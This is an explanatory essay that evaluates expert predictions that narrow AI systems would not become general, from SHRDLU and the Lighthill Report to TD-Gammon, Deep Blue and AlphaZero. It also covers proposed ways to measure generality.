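# Expert claims that narrow AI systems would not become general, and how they fared

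## What it means to say that a narrow system will not become general

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. Since the 1960s, many of their best-known successes have been programs for one task or a few, such as talking about toy blocks, playing chess or Go, or predicting the next word of a text. After each success, some experts said that the ability would not carry over to other tasks, while others expected machines with the full range of human abilities to follow soon. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check.

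We can check a claim that a narrow system will not become general only if we know what the speaker meant, and the usual wording doesn't make that clear. For example, "a Go program will never do anything but play Go" could be about one particular program, the technique behind it, or anything AI research will ever produce.

AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, uses a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values slightly, many thousands of times, until the outputs come close to what the builders want. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They used reinforcement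 learning, a form of trial and error that makes actions more likely when they earn reward. The program played against itself, and the reward was the result of the game. The researchers used the same algorithm, with almost identical settings, for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but they trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random values each time.

The sentence is true as a *system claim*, about one particular program, because the copy that learned Go had never been given a chess position. It is false as a *method claim*, about the technique behind the program, because the same technique produced a chess player that lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine. It is also false as a *field claim*, about anything AI research will produce. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, and their makers often train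 them further to follow instructions and solve problems. By 2023 one such model, GPT-4, was solving problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. A group of researchers took this as "sparks" of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts their claim with the views of its critics.

The method claim does not always fail along with the field claim. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a large number of positions and using chess knowledge that its makers had written in by hand. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, observes that neither the program nor what its makers learned from building it extended beyond similar board games. For Deep Blue, the system claim held, the method claim very nearly held, and only the field claim failed.

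All three are *limit claims*, which say that a system, a method or a field will not reach some stated ability. The claim about a field is the strongest, because if nothing in AI research will ever reach an ability, then no method or program will. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. A sceptic is therefore mistaken to draw a conclusion about AI as a whole from the fact that a Go program can only play Go. An enthusiast is also mistaken to cite a language model as refuting a claim that was only about the Go program.

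A *narrow system* performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. A *general system* handles many unlike tasks, including some that nobody built or trained it for. Generality is a matter of degree. *Transfer* is the use of what a system learned on one task to do better on a different one. A method can be fairly general without any transfer, and AlphaZero is the standard example. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, found no evidence of transfer between games, and expected that even a Go board of a different size might require retraining from scratch. These claims are compatible because the textbook is describing the architecture and Marcus is describing the trained player.

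### Measuring generality

"Many unlike tasks" is still vague, and several researchers have tried to replace it with a number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which receives observations and chooses actions. An environment $\mu$ is what the agent acts in, such as a game or a puzzle, and it sends back observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's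 weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$. $\Upsilon$ is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in $E$, with simpler environments counting more.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is high, but chess carries a tiny weight, and the program earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. By the same reasoning, an AlphaZero Go player that has finished training would score near the bottom.

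Nobody can compute $K$. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the definition as purely theoretical and proposes a workable substitute. It is also unclear how humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might not score far below us. A machine could presumably score well on this scale and still be useless for office work.

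Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how hard those tasks are to generalise to. He objects to scoring performance because a developer can produce skill by writing knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. He defines the difficulty of generalising to a task as the fraction of the shortest program that does well enough on the test that is still missing if you already have the shortest program that was perfect in training. If the training program also passes the test, the fraction is zero, and the task did not require generalisation.

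Chollet's formalism separates a trained system from the method that produced it. A network trained on one game is only a "skill program", and the training algorithm is the "intelligent system". The Go-playing network therefore has no intelligence to measure, and the question becomes how much practice AlphaZero's algorithm needs for each new game. It needs a great deal, with 700,000 training steps per game and 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

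A third approach compares AI with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence, using adapted versions of psychologists' tests, and each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised know-how with economic value. As of August 2026, the paper's website still listed only those two models, so 57% is not an estimate for current systems.

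Even once the ten scores are settled, the total depends on how they are combined. In a plain average, a high score can make up for a low one. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory would reduce its total from 57% to zero, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total under a range of averaging rules, arguing that in people a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs the rest. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose a profile instead of a single total. It compares a system with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, across a somewhat different set of ten faculties.

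Suppose someone said in 2020 that language models would not become general. Whether they were right depends on the definition of "general", which they in all likelihood never gave. On the Hendrycks scale, the claim looks increasingly wrong, though it was not yet refuted as of GPT-5. On Chollet's view, the same scores are much weaker evidence against it, because tests of generality should leave out abilities that people acquire by experience, such as reading and writing. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, and 18 of GPT-4's 27. Nobody can say whether the claim is right on Legg and Hutter's measure.

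### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

A limit claim needs a stated ability, a scope, a horizon and a confidence.

The ability has to be something an outsider could check, such as a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems with known answers on which anyone can compare systems. "Real understanding" does not qualify. Stating the ability in advance also guards against what the historian Pamela McCorduck called the AI effect, in which critics declare after each success that the task never required thinking. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because a person must use general intelligence to learn to play strong chess but a machine need not, so no single skill proves that a machine is general. "No machine will do X" and "no machine will be general" are therefore separate claims, and a machine that does X refutes only the first.

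Scope means saying which systems count, including whether a language model that calls a separate Go engine counts as a Go player. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, similar to deciding that a person gets smarter when handed a calculator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a similar gap in the Hendrycks definition, which does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it.

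The *horizon* is the period for which the claim is meant to hold. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, to the best of his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been applied outside board games. Later events cannot make this statement false, because it only describes the situation as of 2019. It becomes a limit claim only when a reader adds the prediction that the systems will not be applied elsewhere.

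Confidence is the probability the speaker attaches to the claim. It makes it possible to measure *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely come true. Calibration can only be measured across many claims.

Few published claims specify a scope, an ability and a date and also make a definite prediction. Marcus's claim was better than most. He wrote that AlphaZero's mechanisms may well suffice for superhuman play in two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, but "may not suffice" for some other games, let alone for thinking in general. His claim has a scope and a fairly clear ability, but no date, and "may not" is compatible with any outcome. The optimists were no more careful. Marcus complained, fairly, that DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's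 predecessor, declared pure reinforcement learning feasible "even in the most challenging of domains" without saying which domains those were.

One counterexample can refute the claim that a narrow system will never become general, but no number of years without one can confirm it, because a counterexample could still appear later. A list of old "never" claims about the field will therefore contain failures and open cases but no confirmed successes, however good the judgement of the people who made them. The exceptions are claims that someone can prove mathematically and claims about a single finished program whose makers have stopped changing it. A claim with a date, such as "not before 2030", can be judged right or wrong once that date arrives.

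The claim "not with this method" is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that the parties can disagree about what the method was. DeepMind presented AlphaZero as pure reinforcement learning from a blank slate. Marcus replied that it was a hybrid, because the programmers had built in the rules, the layout of the board and a tree search (a procedure for exploring moves and replies). If Marcus is right, AlphaZero's success is weaker evidence of what learning can do on its own than DeepMind suggested.

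AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check, is evidence against the claim that AlphaZero's method works only for board games. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved three of the five problems outside geometry at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, though he runs the company that made both and has an interest in stressing the connection. Google DeepMind (2024) described the program as a language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, so a sceptic can argue that the language model was the new ingredient that mattered. On balance the method claim failed, since the learning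 algorithm carried over. But the verdict depends on the wording, so anyone who makes a method claim has to list the ingredients beforehand. "No program that uses AlphaZero's algorithm will win an Olympiad medal" failed in 2024, when AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry together reached the silver-medal standard, but that result did not refute "No program that learns without any human text will win one".

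### Kinds of evidence

Expert writing about toy-block programs, game players and language models shows who claimed what, for which reasons, and whether the claims held. It does not give a trustworthy failure rate, because people quote the predictions that went spectacularly wrong and forget the dull ones that came true. This *selection effect* makes the remembered cases unrepresentative. Including systems that have stayed narrow through years of use helps to correct for it, since they add correct predictions that people do not quote.

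Arguments from principle try to derive a limit from the nature of a method or of computation itself. A sound argument of this kind could show that machines fitting its premises will never become general, which no track record can show. Researchers have also built tests of abilities they expected systems to lack. These tests define the ability in advance and record when a system passes, but every pass is subject to Chollet's concern that training data or built-in knowledge can produce skill without general ability. Only forecasts with dates and probabilities measure calibration directly, and they do so only over short horizons, since a forecast for 2050 can't be scored until 2050.

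## Claims about micro-worlds, 1960 to the early 1990s

In the 1960s and early 1970s, most AI researchers wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand. They often tested the programs in a *micro-world*, a small artificial setting such as a table of toy blocks. Some of these programs were impressive, and experts disagreed about whether the same methods would work outside micro-worlds.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

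Terry Winograd wrote the most famous of these programs, SHRDLU, as a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Terry Allen Winograd Papers SC1165*. SHRDLU simulated a robot arm above a table of blocks and pyramids, and a person typed commands and questions to it in English. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reprints a sample conversation with Winograd's notes in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992).

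At one point the arm was holding a big red block. The user asked for a block "taller than the one you are holding" and told SHRDLU to "put it into the box". The program had to determine that "one" meant a block, and then deduce which block the arm was holding. It also had to resolve "it", which could have meant either block. SHRDLU printed its assumption that "it" was the taller one, put down the red block, moved a taller blue block into the box and answered "OK".

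This worked because Winograd had given the program everything there was to know about the table. The phrase "pick up" pointed to a stored procedure, and "big", "red" and "block" pointed to tests to run on each object. When asked whether a block could support a pyramid, SHRDLU looked for an example on the table, found one and answered yes. When asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it found none and answered that it didn't know. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, used the word "own" to show how little the program needed to produce a correct answer. SHRDLU correctly answered a question about what the user owned, but only by checking whether an object carried the label "owned". It had no procedure for checking a receipt or for treating someone else's property differently.

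Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, knew how artificial micro-worlds were. In a 1970 memo that Dreyfus quotes, they called each one a "fairyland". They planned to build many small theories of this kind and combine them. They listed what a program would need to know to follow a child's offer to swap a lollipop for a ball, including time, bargaining, pretending and anger. They judged the list "not endless" but "only large".

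Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, describe another success that encouraged them, a program T. G. Evans wrote in 1964 to solve puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which figure?" It described figure A and how A had to change to become B, applied the same change to C and looked for the answer that matched best. It did about as well as fifteen-year-olds. Minsky and Papert admitted that it handled only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience, but still called a theory of this sort "a necessary and important step".

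Attempts to extend SHRDLU made less progress than hoped. A 1973 MIT grant proposal said that work on adding to the program "has not gone very far". Another proposal, in 1975, said that extending such abilities to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward". Winograd, SHRDLU's creator, later called the programs of that period "brittle" because they could not cope with the fragments and metaphors of ordinary speech.

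The *first-step fallacy* is the mistake of taking an early success as proof that the same approach will eventually reach the final goal. Dreyfus, who credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, compared it to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

### What the optimists predicted

In research for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early predictions about AI. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people retelling this history commonly exaggerate the hype.

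Some of the predictions were as bold as their reputation. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines and transforming science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his prediction had failed by 1997.

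Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", which was still false in 1980. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, another researcher complained of imaginary quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", so the quotation shouldn't count for or against anyone.

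The best evidence of what the field as a whole believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% answered within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992. The second group's range ended in 2022, and GPT-4, released the following year, scored only 27% on the Hendrycks scale, so the second group was probably wrong too and the largest group right. People rarely quote the largest group's answer.

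Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful than Simon or Minsky. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which a group of components performed a function together and no single component had an easily described job, which describes a neural network fairly well. In 1963 he called research on simulated nerve nets important but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two, and he was right. At the 1961 discussion where Shannon spoke, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He set no date, so he could not lose the bet, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait.

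### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Machine translation went through a similar cycle earlier. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the program had just 250 words and six grammar rules, yet raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

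Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that such translation was a dream. His example was a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen. Any reader picks the playpen at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. Readers rely on knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and neither the grammar nor the dictionary contains that fact.

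Bar-Hillel's colleagues first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need "a universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. He allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but said nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

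Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English translations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces these to 3⁴, or 81. Although the job then looks almost finished, Bar-Hillel expected the rest to take many times the effort of the first part, and a few percent to remain out of reach however much effort was made. He advised having human editors correct the machine's output.

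In 1960 Bar-Hillel ruled out fully automatic, high-quality translation only for "the foreseeable future", and that claim held. A US advisory committee found in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled its funding. But in 1962 Bar-Hillel went further, writing that it seemed "quite certain" to him and a growing minority that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". This was wrong, and so was his 1960 claim that no "imaginable program" could determine that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen". Language models now interpret the sentence correctly. That alone proves little, since the sentence has been in print for more than sixty years, but the models also handle new sentences of the same kind.

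Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write down background knowledge for the machine. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers. Language models use the surrounding words, as Weaver proposed, but they get their background knowledge by training on far more text than surrounds any one word. Bar-Hillel had little hope for that approach, and his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics".

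### The combinatorial explosion

The best-known general argument against extending micro-world programs was the *combinatorial explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program has $b$ options at each of $d$ steps, the number of sequences it could examine is

$$N = b^{d}$$

With ten options per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, 10 billion of ten and 10²⁰ of twenty. A computer that checks a million sequences per second needs a tenth of a second for five steps, just under three hours for ten, and about three million years for twenty. Faster machines barely help, because a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Reducing the number of options helps much more. With three options per step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps, which the original computer can check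 in under an hour. Researchers called the rules of thumb that discard unpromising options *heuristics*.

In the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as the one general cause of AI's disappointments. He accepted that heuristics worked, but pointed out that people had supplied them. In a chess program, for example, the formula for evaluating positions drew on human experience, while the computer contributed speed and reliability. He thought the explosion would "violently" oppose extending SHRDLU's methods to a much wider subject, since even a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks.

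John McCarthy, who founded the AI project at Stanford, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose comments were published with Lighthill's report, objected that nobody could yet know how well heuristics would work with a large body of knowledge. He called Lighthill's doubt on this point "almost an act of faith".

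These replies are reasonable, but Sutherland also conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. I think this was the real obstacle, and it took decades to overcome. AlphaZero learned its heuristic, a network that estimates which moves are worth examining, from its own games.

### Lighthill's report, claim by claim

The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked Lighthill, an outsider to AI, for an independent view of the field, and he spent two months reading and consulting researchers. He approved of work on automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but condemned the general research on robots, language and problem solving that was supposed to connect the two. According to a history of AI cited by Muehlhauser, the British government relied on his report when it ended support for AI in all but two universities.

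Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and declined to speculate beyond 2000, which is a fair horizon for the claims he left undated.

| Lighthill's claim | Method or date named | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with a large knowledge base in the 20th century | Date: 2000 | Large language models, the first plausible candidates, arrived around 2020 | Held |
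| SHRDLU's methods will not extend to a much wider world | Method | MIT reported little progress in 1973 and 1975, and later language systems used other methods | Held |
| Handwriting recognition appears "completely out of reach" | Neither | A Bell Labs neural network read handwritten zip-code digits in 1989, and banks used such networks on cheques by the late 1990s | Failed |
| Learning to recognise words from many speakers is feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | Method, loosely: "learning techniques" | Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx handled about 1,000 words in 1988, and general dictation software was on sale in 1997 | Failed |
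| Programs succeed only when their makers build in detailed knowledge of the domain | Neither | By 1992 a backgammon program had reached tournament level without expert principles, and AlphaZero followed in 2017 | Held for about 20 years, then failed |
| AI will split into separate fields tied to their applications | Date: about 1997 | Vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences by the mid-1980s, but AI survived as a field, and neural networks later gave its branches a shared method | Half right |
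| The 1970s are the wrong decade to start on tutoring programs that converse freely | Date: 1980 | Tutors of this kind became practical with the language models of the 2020s | Held |

The claims with a definite date or a specific method did much better than the others. A strict reader could excuse the claim about handwriting, since "appears" describes the situation in 1972. As a forecast to the end of the century, it failed about ten years before the century ended.

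The speech claim failed because the combinatorial explosion, which Lighthill blamed for the tiny vocabularies, only affects programs that have to examine every possibility. Sphinx used a statistical model that treats speech as a path through hidden states, where each state depends only on the one before. With $n$ states and $t$ steps there are $n^t$ paths, but a program can find the best one by storing only the best path to each state so far, which takes about $n^2 t$ comparisons. For ten states and twenty steps, that is 2,000 comparisons instead of 10²⁰. Andrew Viterbi had published this procedure in 1967, five years before Lighthill wrote.

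The split that Lighthill predicted had already partly begun. The chemist and psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, commenting on Lighthill's report, suggested "cognitive science" as a name for the study of human thought using computer models, and a field of that name formed. The computer scientist Roger Needham called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed set of activities.

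Lighthill's opponents made no better predictions. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would get well beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program that year. He also expected master-level chess to require programs that recognise patterns and divide a position into subproblems, because better searching would not be enough. This claim about the limits of search, made by an optimist, failed when Deep Blue later beat the world champion mainly by searching.

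McCarthy's most general prediction is harder to score. Researchers kept inventing schemes they hoped could handle any problem, given the knowledge a human has about it. He thought that "most likely, one of them will eventually prove adequate". He gave no date, so the prediction can never be shown false. Language models are a general scheme of a sort, but they learn most of their knowledge from text, whereas the schemes McCarthy listed needed people to supply it. Whether language models prove him right depends on how loosely one reads "formalism", his term for these schemes.

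### Dreyfus, hand-written rules and neural networks

Dreyfus first attacked AI in 1965, in a report that compared it to alchemy, and expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Critics replied that he had ignored the most recent work, most notably SHRDLU. He answered in the 1979 edition that SHRDLU's table of blocks was not a small piece of the everyday world. The worlds of business and the theatre are parts of everyday life, he argued, and people understand them because they already understand the rest of it. The blocks table leaves out the rest, so joining many such tables would never produce it. For example, Minsky and Papert had proposed a small theory of flattery to explain why a fox praises a crow's voice. Dreyfus pointed out that understanding flattery requires understanding purposes and intentions, which are part of every area of human life.

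Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense consists mostly of skills, which people acquire by having bodies and growing up in a culture, and he doubted that anyone could turn those skills into facts and rules. He also saw a problem with finding the right fact when it is needed, because a program that searches its store of facts gets slower as the store grows, while a person who knows more about a situation usually sees what matters in it faster.

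Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report expecting to dislike it and found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He adds that AI researchers hardly responded, and often misrepresented Dreyfus when they did. Papert was one of the few to reply at length, in a 1968 memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus later thanked him, among others, for making the book harder to dismiss. Dreyfus caused some of the confusion himself by often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with hand-written rules. His arguments support only a claim about that method, though his title makes one about the whole field.

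The 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book includes predictions from both sides, which is rare. Douglas Lenat was leading Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the common sense that encyclopedia writers take for granted, and gave it a 60% chance of success. Dreyfus thought it "highly likely" that the dream of building intelligence from such representations would be over by the end of the century. Cyc continued for decades but did not produce general intelligence, and most researchers moved to other methods. Dreyfus was right, although one failure does not show that Lenat's 60% estimate was badly calibrated.

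By then researchers had returned to neural networks, after a long lull that followed a 1969 proof about the limits of the simplest ones. Dreyfus welcomed the networks as an alternative to rules, but wrote that the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He told the story, possibly apocryphal, of a network that the army trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It seemed to work, but then someone noticed that all the tank photographs had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of which similarities matter, and that this probably required something like a human brain, body and set of concerns. He also believed that the brain gathered statistics on a scale far beyond any foreseeable computer. He therefore thought substantial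 progress in the foreseeable future was "highly unlikely".

Later neural networks support his attack on hand-written rules but refute his forecast about networks. They succeeded by learning from examples, without anyone writing out common sense as facts, as his earlier argument would suggest. But they did so without a body or a human upbringing. Computers became powerful enough to gather the statistics he thought were out of reach, and text written by people turned out to contain much of the human sense of what is relevant. Networks still sometimes learn the wrong cue, as he described, but this weakness did not limit them in the way he expected.

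A defender of Dreyfus could answer that language models lack the bodily skills that common sense requires. Dreyfus had already faced a version of this dispute when Lenat's side cited Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who could not use her hands to read braille, and who acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, feelings and social skills, and that these might be necessary for learning from books at all. Language models have no body, yet they answer everyday questions that no program of the 1970s could answer. The defender can still say that this isn't real understanding, but nobody could check that claim.

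Dreyfus had warned against treating early successes as proof of eventual success. But his case against neural networks relied partly on inferring eventual failure from their early difficulties, which he compared with those of the 1960s programs. As late as 2012 he saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI. That autumn, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

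## Claims about game-playing programs, from backgammon to Go

A board game is also a micro-world, because a few fixed rules govern it and nothing outside the board matters. Between 1992 and 2017, researchers built programs that matched or beat the best human players at backgammon, chess and Go. Each success restarted the argument over whether its method would work for anything else.

### TD-Gammon and the belief that backgammon was special

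Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, presented TD-Gammon in 1992. Its neural network estimated who would win from any backgammon position, and the program chose whichever legal move led to the position with the best estimate. It learned by *self-play*, which means that it improved by playing against itself. "TD" stands for temporal difference, the gap between the network's estimates before and after a move. In its simplest form, the training rule is

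$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimate for the position at move $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets how far training shifts that estimate towards the next one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

The first version started with no knowledge of strategy. According to *Learning to Play*, it played about as well as an intermediate human player and an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert knowledge. Tesauro then added features that experts look at, such as the chance that the opponent will hit an exposed piece. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) reported in *Reinforcement Learning* that one version lost to top professionals by only 13 points over 51 games. They also wrote that nobody had come close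 to repeating this success in another game, and that it was an open question whether anyone could.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recalled that early attempts at chess, Go and checkers had gone less well. They wrote that this led to "a widespread belief" that the approach worked only in backgammon. The one source they cite is a 1996 paper by Pollack and Blair, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*

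Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network without any reinforcement learning. They started with all 3,980 weights at zero. In each round, they added random noise to the weights to make a mutant, then played it against the current network. If the mutant won at least three games out of four (later five out of six, then seven out of eight), they moved the network's weights 5% of the way towards the mutant's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a strong program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success to self-play and the nature of backgammon, and that its learning rule was not essential. Tesauro disputed this because their players were much weaker than the networks he had reported in 1992.

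Backgammon suits self-play for several reasons. Draws are impossible, and even two players who move at random will eventually finish a game. In chess, a program can learn to draw against itself forever and stop improving. Mnih and colleagues summarise Pollack and Blair's explanation as being that the dice push the program into varied positions. But Pollack and Blair wrote that the dice alone were not enough, since others had added randomness to different games with little success. They thought it mattered more that a lucky roll can change who is winning even late in the game.

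Some researchers did hold the sceptical view. Pollack and Blair wrote that both training methods "would clearly fail" in other games of this scale, though they hoped that researchers could recast other problems to resemble backgammon. It is harder to establish how widespread the belief was, because the 1996 survey left the question open. Mnih and colleagues also had some reason to stress the belief, since they were about to refute it.

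Mnih and colleagues took TD-Gammon as the starting point for a program that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Its network estimated the total future reward from each possible joystick action. The program trained on random samples from its last million steps of play, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently. The researchers trained a separate network of the same design for each of seven games, and the program beat a human expert at three. In Breakout it averaged 168 points to the expert's 31. It did far worse at games that require longer plans, such as Seaquest, where it averaged 1,705 points to the expert's 28,010. But the results showed that temporal-difference learning with a neural network could work outside backgammon.

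### Deep Blue and its silicon chessboard

IBM designed both Deep Blue and its special chips for chess. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe 480 of these chips, each with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits that served as a chessboard and generated legal moves. During the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches.

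Deep Blue's chips judged a position by adding up the values of about 8,000 features, most of which the team had created or tuned by hand. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a column blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the match. Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 games made the machine more likely to choose moves that strong players had favoured. Almost none of this would have helped with another game. The team could not even add a new chess feature to the hardware without making new chips.

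Experts had begun to dismiss Deep Blue's achievement a year before it won its match against Kasparov. When it won one game of their first match in 1996, the philosopher John Searle said that this was no more important than a pocket calculator's skill at adding. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once treated chess as a creative endeavour, said he now realised that chess didn't require thought. Herbert Simon disagreed and was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it selected which moves to examine. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported all three views.

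In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher McDermott (1997) reported that many people were saying Deep Blue's victory had no bearing on the future of AI. He agreed that the machine was too narrow to be intelligent, since it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it couldn't be intelligent because it searched "blindly". He pointed out that any explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as the firing of a single neuron presumably isn't.

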